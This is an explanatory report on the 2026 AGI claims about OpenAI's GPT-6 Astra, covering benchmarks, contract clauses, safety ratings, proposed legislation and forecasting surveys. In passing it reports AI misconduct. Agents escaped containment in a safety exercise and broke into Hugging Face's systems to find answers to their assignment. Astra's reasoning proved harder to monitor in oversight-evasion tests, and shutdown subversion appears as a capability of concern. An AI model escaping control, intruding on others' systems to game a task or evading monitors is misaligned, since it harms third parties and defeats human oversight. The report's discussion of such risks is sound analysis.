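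Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The second phase of Legg's test for minimal AGI is a search for such failures. High benchmark scores can't replace that search, because benchmarks contain only tasks chosen in advance and the search is for tasks that nobody thought to include.

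Within days of the two statements, OpenAI also disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society considered this result separately from Astra's, because when abilities are spread over several systems, no single system necessarily has them all. This distinction matters more for AGI than for most claims about AI, because a company with one program that proves theorems and another that drives cars has only two narrow systems.

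Brockman said that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time". If AGI exists as soon as some company has it in-house, a stronger unreleased model is evidence for that date. Huang's post implied that Astra itself is AGI, and the unreleased model is not evidence for that.

### The charter's definition and office work

Brockman could have used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that beat humans at "most economically valuable work". The company has also used a looser definition, AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in reply which humans the systems would be smarter than, at what, and with which tools.

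Three of the published scores are most relevant to the charter. Business Standard describes OSWorld 2.0 as a test of how well a model operates a computer, Agents' Last Exam as a set of realistic office tasks, and AutomationBench as a test of automating multi-step work. The table includes GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and its last column gives the highest score OpenAI lists for an Anthropic model.

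| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

These figures are good evidence of progress. Astra scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on AutomationBench, and it took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it is hard to argue that Astra can take over long office workflows unattended, since it scored less than half the marks on the test designed to measure that.

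These scores can't show whether Astra outperforms humans, because OpenAI published no human scores beside them. Astra's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam is its share of the marks on a difficult test, though it is easy to misread as a percentage of human ability. That score would beat experienced office workers if they averaged 50% under the same conditions, but it would be far behind them if they averaged 90%.

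The OSWorld figure comes from the part of the test that works without internet access, and it includes partial credit. A system could score 72.6% by finishing 726 of 1,000 tasks and making no progress on the rest, or by doing 72.6% of the work on every task and finishing none. An employer would find the first system very useful but might find the second worse than useless, because someone would have to discover what was missing each time.

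The charter's word "most" refers to work across the whole economy, including nursing and plumbing, and none of these tests is a sample of what people are paid to do. OpenAI has built a benchmark, GDPval, to measure economically valuable real-world work, but TechRepublic noted that the company left it out of the launch materials. Although a GDPval score would not have proved Brockman right, it would have measured the charter's standard more directly than anything OpenAI published.

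"Highly autonomous" is also a hard standard to meet. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify that weekend. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Astra may well need less supervision than its predecessor did, but a benchmark that scores only the finished playlist would not measure this difference in supervision.

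OpenAI's own tables also list scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Astra got 61.2, barely above its predecessor's 60.9, while Claude Fable 5.1 got 65.7. Astra led on many individual tests, including computer use, but anyone who calls it AGI because of its general ability has to explain why the Claude models don't qualify too.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

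Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of generative AI, answered Huang within hours. He complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and of a corporate takeover of a scientific question. He also referred to ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, ask whether AI will be able to do the following:

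1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
3. Write short biographies without making anything up.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.
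8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If a panel of judges finds that AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage needs a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even at those stakes, so he was very confident.

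Marcus credited Astra with only one or two of the ten tasks, according to a short news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. The tenth is the easiest to credit because Astra helped check the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's launch post has nothing on films or novels, so the low count partly reflects a lack of tests for those tasks.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks on the list look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. The scoring supports the objection, because nearly everyone alive would fail the three prize-winning tasks, and a system that did the other seven perfectly would still fall short in the bet. Marcus and Brundage included such tasks deliberately, though, drawing the list from two earlier essays by Marcus, one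 about AGI and the other about matching leading humans.

The test is therefore much better at confirming AGI than at ruling it out. A system that passed would satisfy most definitions, since it could both laugh at the right moment and write like a celebrated novelist, but one that failed might still match an ordinary adult at everything. Marcus could use the list to show that Astra had not met a public standard set well before its release, but not that it fell short of minimal AGI. His complaint that Huang had offered no definition is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the list.

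The bet is on whether "AI systems" can do eight tasks, which might allow several specialised systems to share the work. *2025 in AI predictions* records an earlier forecast by Marcus that no "single system" would manage more than four by the end of 2025. The single-system version is the better test of generality, for the same reason that the AGI Society kept the internal model's proof separate.

### Musk, LeCun and superintelligence

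By November, some people had moved on from "AGI" to "superintelligence". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude. Two days later Elon Musk wrote on X, "Undeniable superintelligence has arrived. Welcome to the singularity." The singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI far surpasses people and accelerates technology. Musk did not say which model he meant (El Cronista, 2026).

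The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that he had just learned that we have superintelligence, "but we still don't have level 5 self-driving", meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere and in all conditions. Musk's company Tesla has been promising self-driving cars for years. LeCun added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots still can't match what an eight-year-old does without training.

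Musk and LeCun were both describing real features of AI in 2026. Musk was referring to its greatest achievement, a proof that had eluded mathematicians for more than 160 years, and LeCun to some of its most serious weaknesses. A system can be superhuman at mathematics without being superhuman in general, so the proof doesn't establish Musk's claim. A superintelligence that couldn't drive would still be extraordinary, but LeCun's figure of 20 hours is harder to set aside because it concerns how much practice a learner needs, and Chollet defines intelligence in those terms.

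### What the declarations changed

The label "AGI" changed nothing for people who wanted to use Astra. OpenAI gave the model first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying customers, at prices that did not depend on the label. One specific ability did affect the release. OpenAI had judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without step-by-step guidance, which put it in the "Critical" category of the company's safety rules. The company therefore slowed the release to do more testing and blocked the most dangerous uses.

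Regulators had no reason to respond to the term "AGI" either. The US government looked at Astra before its release and, Brockman said, asked for no changes. Developers take part in that review voluntarily, and the director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models it covers. The European Commission can evaluate a model once it is on the market if the documentation is inadequate or a scientific panel raises an alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) concludes that nobody cleared the model in the US or the EU.

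Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models the same week. They must have prepared these before Brockman spoke, so the updates are evidence of a race but not of a reaction to his claim. Investors had their first chance to respond to Huang on Tuesday 8 September, after a long weekend. Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, a data-centre company closely tied to OpenAI, rose 15%. Luria said this was because Astra had put OpenAI back in front for the first time in about a year. A lead for OpenAI is a reason to buy CoreWeave whether or not Astra is AGI.

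Halperin would watch real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. He thinks share prices are a poor guide because competition could keep AI companies' profits low even if the technology transforms the economy. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and companies that expect fast growth want to borrow, so both push rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors expected the 10% annual growth that some heads of AI companies talk about, real rates would be near 10%.

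They were far from it, and Astra hardly moved them. Halperin also cited work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point, on average, around major model releases. He attributes the fall to disappointment, but it could also reflect fear, since frightened investors buy government bonds and push yields down. Neither explanation is consistent with investors having just learned that a boom is imminent.

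The declarations were of little use to forecasters because they didn't specify an event that a forecast could be checked against. Legg, for one, did not change his forecast date. The jump on AutomationBench from 18.1% to 41.4% was more useful for predicting when AI will do office work, because forecasters can compare the new score with the next model's.

### If OpenAI had published only the scores

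The launch post contained most of what people needed to judge Astra, and it didn't use the word "AGI". If Brockman and Huang had said nothing about AGI, customers would have had the same product and researchers the same numbers. In tests of whether the model could evade oversight, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, a decline that OpenAI itself called serious. Axios mentioned this finding near the end of a report whose headline was about the AGI era, and the public might have heard more about it without the AGI claims.

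Brockman's use of the term "AGI" was still informative. He sees unreleased models and has watched every earlier one from inside OpenAI, so it is useful to know that he thinks the threshold is close, even if he won't say where it is. Few people outside the field could have inferred that from an AutomationBench score.

His claim also gave critics something to check. OpenAI chose which scores to publish, and readers can't tell from a list of scores which tests are missing. Once the company's president had said "AGI", reporters could consult the charter, look for a measurement of economically valuable work among the published scores, and find that GDPval wasn't included.

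## Contracts and rules triggered by AGI or by a named capability

Until April 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft attached legal and financial consequences to the term "AGI". Huxiu puts Microsoft's income from the partnership between 2023 and 2025 at about $30 billion, most of it from selling computing power, so both companies had good reason to care what the term meant. In September 2026, Brockman correctly told reporters that "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract.

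### The clause and its versions

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI announced that it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). If OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would have no rights to the technology that followed. Huxiu traces this exclusion to the promise in OpenAI's charter that AGI would benefit all of humanity. The reasoning was that AGI was too important for one company to own.

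The phrase "most economically valuable work" in the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI is too loose to settle a dispute over money. In December 2024, The Information reported a different definition from an unpublished agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft signed in 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, a total of about $100 billion.

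The definition is less exact than it sounds, because the test was whether the systems had the *ability* to generate $100 billion in profits, and someone would have had to judge that before the money came in. It also has little to do with general intelligence. A company could earn that much from a very good advertising system, while price competition could keep the profits of a truly general one far lower. The definition does make sense as a way of protecting investors, since AGI would arrive only when OpenAI could afford to pay them everything they were due.

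OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company and Microsoft's stake came to roughly 27%. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published identical announcements of new terms that do not mention AGI.

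| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, even for models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No change announced |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
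| OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed for all products |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) take to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The analysts also describe a commercial reason for renegotiating. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI planned to use Amazon's chips, and Microsoft had hinted at a dispute. The new terms let OpenAI sell through Amazon and ended Microsoft's revenue payments to OpenAI. Because these other terms changed at the same time, the removal of the clause is poor evidence of how close either company thought AGI was.

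### The cost of a vague trigger

Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI owes Microsoft $10 billion a year for six years, and that declaring AGI would cancel the remaining payments. OpenAI would then have a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft would have a reason to deny that any system qualifies. A premature declaration would be pointless if the contract defined AGI clearly, but OpenAI might win a dispute over a vague definition. If OpenAI still owed $40 billion and had a 30% chance of winning, the declaration would be worth an expected $12 billion to it before legal costs, even if most experts thought it wrong.

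Microsoft can foresee when it signs that OpenAI might escape the remaining payments. If it expects a 20% chance of this each year, a promise of $60 billion is worth only about $30 billion to it, and it will invest less or ask for more in return. It would also be paying for research whose success would end its rights.

OpenAI and Microsoft could agree on a price for the risk if they agreed on its size, but a vague definition of AGI makes its size hard to agree on. Suppose OpenAI puts the yearly chance of a declaration at only 5%, and Microsoft puts it higher. OpenAI then expects the clause to save it about $10 billion, while Microsoft expects to lose about $30 billion. Both would gain if Microsoft gave up something worth $20 billion to have the clause removed. If OpenAI thought a declaration was more likely than Microsoft did, there would be no such bargain with these numbers, although removing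 the clause would still save both companies the cost of a lawsuit.

Using an expert panel stops OpenAI from deciding alone whether it has reached AGI, but doesn't define AGI. Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's announcement gave the definition the panel would use, so the experts might have disagreed too. The October 2025 agreement probably did more good by making less depend on the decision. It guaranteed Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, so a declaration of AGI could no longer cut off Microsoft's access.

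A fixed date in 2032 prevents disputes over whether AGI has arrived, but it also abandons the clause's original purpose, because the licence's expiry no longer depends on AI progress. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will keep its licence for another four years, and if nobody has built it by 2033, the licence will have expired anyway. The fixed date also left Brockman free to say "Welcome to the AGI era", which under the October terms could have started an argument about whether OpenAI had just declared AGI.

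### What "Critical" required

OpenAI's own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, use named capabilities instead. The company first published them in December 2023. They rate each model separately for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical weapons, and for AI self-improvement, and the two main levels are "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

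- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first of its models to meet the threshold. The weakest evidence for this is Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used one it remembered from 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 flaws that had become public after its training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

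OpenAI's security experts then ran longer trials in which they could supervise Astra but not give it ideas. Astra received a goal, source code and standard tools, and could direct up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had built an attack that escaped a web browser's protections. The experts found that the tested version lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra started with an ordinary user's account on a well-protected operating system and gained full control in less than 12 hours.

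An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for the previous model, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The first condition requires "many" systems that are "hardened", and OpenAI described only two targets in its own long trials. A strict reader could reasonably have rated Astra below Critical. The rule has vague words, as the charter does, but the dispute here is over how many systems are needed and how well protected they must be. Testing Astra on ten more targets would do much to settle it.

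OpenAI also acted before it had proof. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's activity as an agent. It did not say that Astra met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Acting on a reasonable suspicion makes the exact position of the threshold less important, because a borderline model gets the precautions either way.

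After the rating, customers could buy Astra but not use all of its hacking ability. OpenAI limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. No one could have worked out which requests to block just from knowing that Astra was AGI.

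OpenAI still judges its own models, much as its board once had the power to declare AGI. But a Critical rating delays a product, whereas a declaration of AGI would have released the company from obligations. Outsiders therefore have more reason to believe OpenAI when it rates a model Critical than when it decides that a model falls short, as it did when it placed Astra below High for self-improvement. It treated Astra as High for biological and chemical weapons. A single verdict on whether Astra is AGI would hide these separate ratings. Anthropic also has a threshold for a specific capability, AI that speeds up research.

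### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A company can adjust its own rules as it learns, but a criminal law has to tell people in advance what they may not do. On 3 September 2026, the day of Astra's release, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders cited a recent incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find answers to their assignment. Congress has not passed the bill.

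Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Companies that break the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

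The first definition sets a surprisingly low bar. An AI only has to match humans to count as a superintelligence, although the term is usually kept for AI that far surpasses them, and a "broad range" of tasks may not include most tasks. System X, which proves theorems and otherwise performs like a typical skilled adult, would very probably meet this definition and be banned, even though it fails Legg's test for *minimal* AGI.

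The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. Existing AI might also meet the main definition. A prosecutor could cite Astra's score of 56% on a set of virology questions where human experts averaged 22%, along with its results in mathematics and programming. The defence would reply that these are only a few areas in which AI is strong. The outcome would be uncertain, which is a serious flaw in a law that can send people to prison.

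The sponsors can reasonably answer that a ban has to take effect before anyone builds what it forbids. A law that applied only to systems able to overthrow a government might come too late to be enforced. Inspectors also couldn't safely test for that ability by letting a system try, so they would have to look for earlier signs. The bill would have the new regulator supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. These are much easier to observe than superintelligence, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that existing systems can already conduct such cyberattacks. Reason considers it a defect that the bill would cover present systems, but someone who thinks those systems are already too dangerous would see that as the purpose of the law. More precise wording would clarify this disagreement but not resolve it.

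### RAND's triggers

Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to decide in advance what evidence would make them revise their plans. They cite exercises from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected. As alternatives, they propose watching for two events:

- AI systems can complete software engineering projects of several weeks without help.
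- AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research.

Either event would call for a review of any plan that assumes AGI is a long way off.

Astra's attack on the browser shows how hard the first trigger could be to apply. The attack took 41 hours in total, without expert guidance. That is well short of "several weeks" if the phrase means the machine's working time. If it means the time a skilled person would need, the attack may qualify, but OpenAI did not estimate that time. Officials would also have to decide whether breaking software counts as engineering it, and whether the system must succeed nine times out of ten or only once.

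The test for a named capability can be written in advance. For example, a government could choose 20 projects that each took experienced programmers at least three weeks, and require a system to finish 16 of them to the satisfaction of outside reviewers. Some people would think 16 was too many or too few, but they could all check the result. A definition of AGI is harder to make this precise because people disagree about which abilities it should include.

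The research trigger is even harder to apply. Half of AI research could mean half of the hours, tasks or useful results. Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, which was below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. But debugging is only one part of research, so even a perfect score would not show how much of AI research had been automated. The records needed to measure that are also inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to develop standard ways of measuring automation, but expect each to hesitate to share figures that could help its competitors or attract regulators.

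Computing power is easier to measure. The October 2025 agreement used it to limit the models Microsoft could build with OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before it was declared. Sarma and colleagues consider such limits crude, since systems trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in ability, and developers may design their models to stay just under them. Benchmark scores also go out of date. OpenAI has already retired two of the tests it used to identify High cybersecurity capability because recent models score too well on them.

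For these reasons, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and many other supposed thresholds without a dramatic change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Vagueness therefore does less harm in their triggers than in the Microsoft clause or the Sanders bill. A false alarm would lead a government to hold some unnecessary meetings, whereas a mistaken verdict on AGI could have cost Microsoft billions of dollars. The drawback is that a government can hold a review and then do nothing.

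No single trigger would suit every purpose. A test of software projects would miss a system that was mediocre at programming but dangerous in biology. Sarma and colleagues argue that security agencies should respond as soon as someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if the system is not yet on sale. Labour policy can wait for measurable changes in jobs and wages, although governments would need to prepare unemployment insurance and retraining years earlier.

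## Expert surveys and how the wording moves the date

The wording of a question can move an AGI forecast by almost 70 years. In October 2023, a large group of AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a date of 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks and the two questions are therefore nearly the same.

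### Every task or every occupation

Both dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in 2025. They contacted people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 answered one about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions included instructions to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

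Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The average curve for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. So 2047 is not a date that most researchers agreed on, or strictly the middle researcher's answer.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
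|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 and already found the gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation, which has never been less than 69 years. These distant dates are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier, while the dates for 32 more specific achievements moved only one year earlier on average.

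The researchers predicted later dates for full automation than for HLMI. Full automation should come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers are inconsistent, but they point out two differences between the questions.

One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". A researcher who feared a world war would have ignored that risk when dating HLMI but included it when dating full automation of labor. The risk would have to be large to explain the whole gap, though. Suppose researchers thought HLMI was 80% likely by 2116 if nothing disrupted science. To lower that to 50%, they would have to see a 37.5% chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent automation altogether.

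The two questions also differed in what came just before them. People asked about full automation had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who had just answered 2100 for midwives could hardly answer 2047 for all occupations. The phrase "every task" doesn't prompt people to think of the hardest case.

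Some respondents may also have overlooked the instruction about feasibility, because the word "occupation" brings to mind employers, unions and customers. Even Sarma and colleagues at RAND describe the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the instruction told respondents to leave deployment out. A busy researcher answering the survey could have read the question the same way.

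A simpler change in wording had a large effect even when the definition of HLMI stayed the same. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how likely HLMI was by certain dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They asked the other half in how many years its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents given dates put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057, while those given probabilities put it 17 years away, in 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two results.

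The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents answered before AI agents could do much useful programming, and they expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce a publishable mathematical theorem. The survey remains useful as an experiment on the respondents, because it shows how unreliable a single date from such a survey is.

### AGI by 2050, if it comes this century

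The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also polls "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events, and members of the public. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI in this survey meant a system on sale to customers that meets two conditions:

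- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The standard is human performance in 2025, which partly meets Togelius's demand for a dated list of tasks. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would *agree* that such a system exists, and then the year this would happen, assuming it does. They did not forecast when the system itself would exist. After the arguments of September 2026, it is easy to imagine the panel agreeing only some years after the system is built.

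The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. It is tempting to report that experts expect AGI by 2050, but that leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't come this century. For superforecasters, the chance by 2047 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts also gave years for 25% and 75%, so more of their curve can be worked out:

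| Year | Chance if AGI comes this century | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them gives an unconditional median of about 2057.

Even this is rough, because the expert with the median probability need not be the expert with the median year. Take a panel of three invented forecasters:

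| | Chance this century | Median year if so | Chance by 2050 if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 95% | 2035 | 80% | 76% |
| Dev | 80% | 2060 | 30% | 24% |
| Eve | 30% | 2050 | 50% | 15% |

The group's medians are 80% and 2050, the same as the real experts', so multiplying as before gives a 40% chance by 2050. But the median of the three forecasters' overall chances is only 24%. With other invented forecasters, multiplying the medians could give too low a figure instead. A survey can avoid this problem by calculating each person's overall forecast and then taking the median.

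The panel's date was later than the 2023 survey's, which is surprising for two reasons. The panel's definition is in most respects easier to meet than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and allows a machine to fail a tenth of the tasks and cost five times as much as a person. The panel also answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The later date may be partly due to the need for most of the panel to agree, and partly to the choice of people, since the 2023 survey included economists and policy researchers only if they had published at AI venues.

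Forecasters may also be answering out of habit. Sarma and colleagues mention an old pattern in which forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever anyone asks. The dates from the 2023 and 2026 surveys, 2047 and 2050, both fit this pattern, since each was 24 years away. But the evidence for the pattern is thin, and researchers surveyed in 2016 put HLMI 45 years away.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10, but the figures above give only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, so they aren't strictly comparable, but many experts seem to think AI could matter as much as agriculture did without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

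### How good the forecasts have been

The same panel also made short-term forecasts, which can be checked much sooner than those for 2050. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that an AI can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At 80% success, the best result was 1.5 hours when polling opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before polling closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, AI had already made most of the progress that the median expert and superforecaster expected by the end of it.

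Experts gave even odds that the figure would reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028. If it kept doubling every seven months, roughly the rate METR found from 2019 to 2025 for tasks completed with 50% success, it would pass eight hours in early 2027. Both median forecasts therefore imply a slowdown, which the panelists may have had good reasons to expect.

Earlier forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, which included questions about AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI went on to make on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts gave it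 24.6%. Both groups did worst on the Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had given that result an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%.

The same few advances in language models probably caused all four surprises, so the fact that they went in the same direction is weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent errors would be. The forecasters were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. It is more worrying that, across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The group's median was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat the formula.

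In late 2025 the median expert on the newer panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

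The largest misses were in mathematics. Benjamin Todd, a panel member, reviews 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came in September 2026, nearly three decades earlier. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and he counts himself among those who were wrong.

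Todd says his early forecasts went wrong for two reasons. He expected progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace, and he assumed test scores would rise in a straight line. When AI improves by a constant factor, a score that has gone from 2% to 4% may next reach 8%, but a straight-line forecast would give 6%. He finds that heads of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. The cautious forecasters did better on economics. Most expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there has been none.

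One group did forecast the benchmarks well. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly early in their careers, whom it had reached through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
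| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
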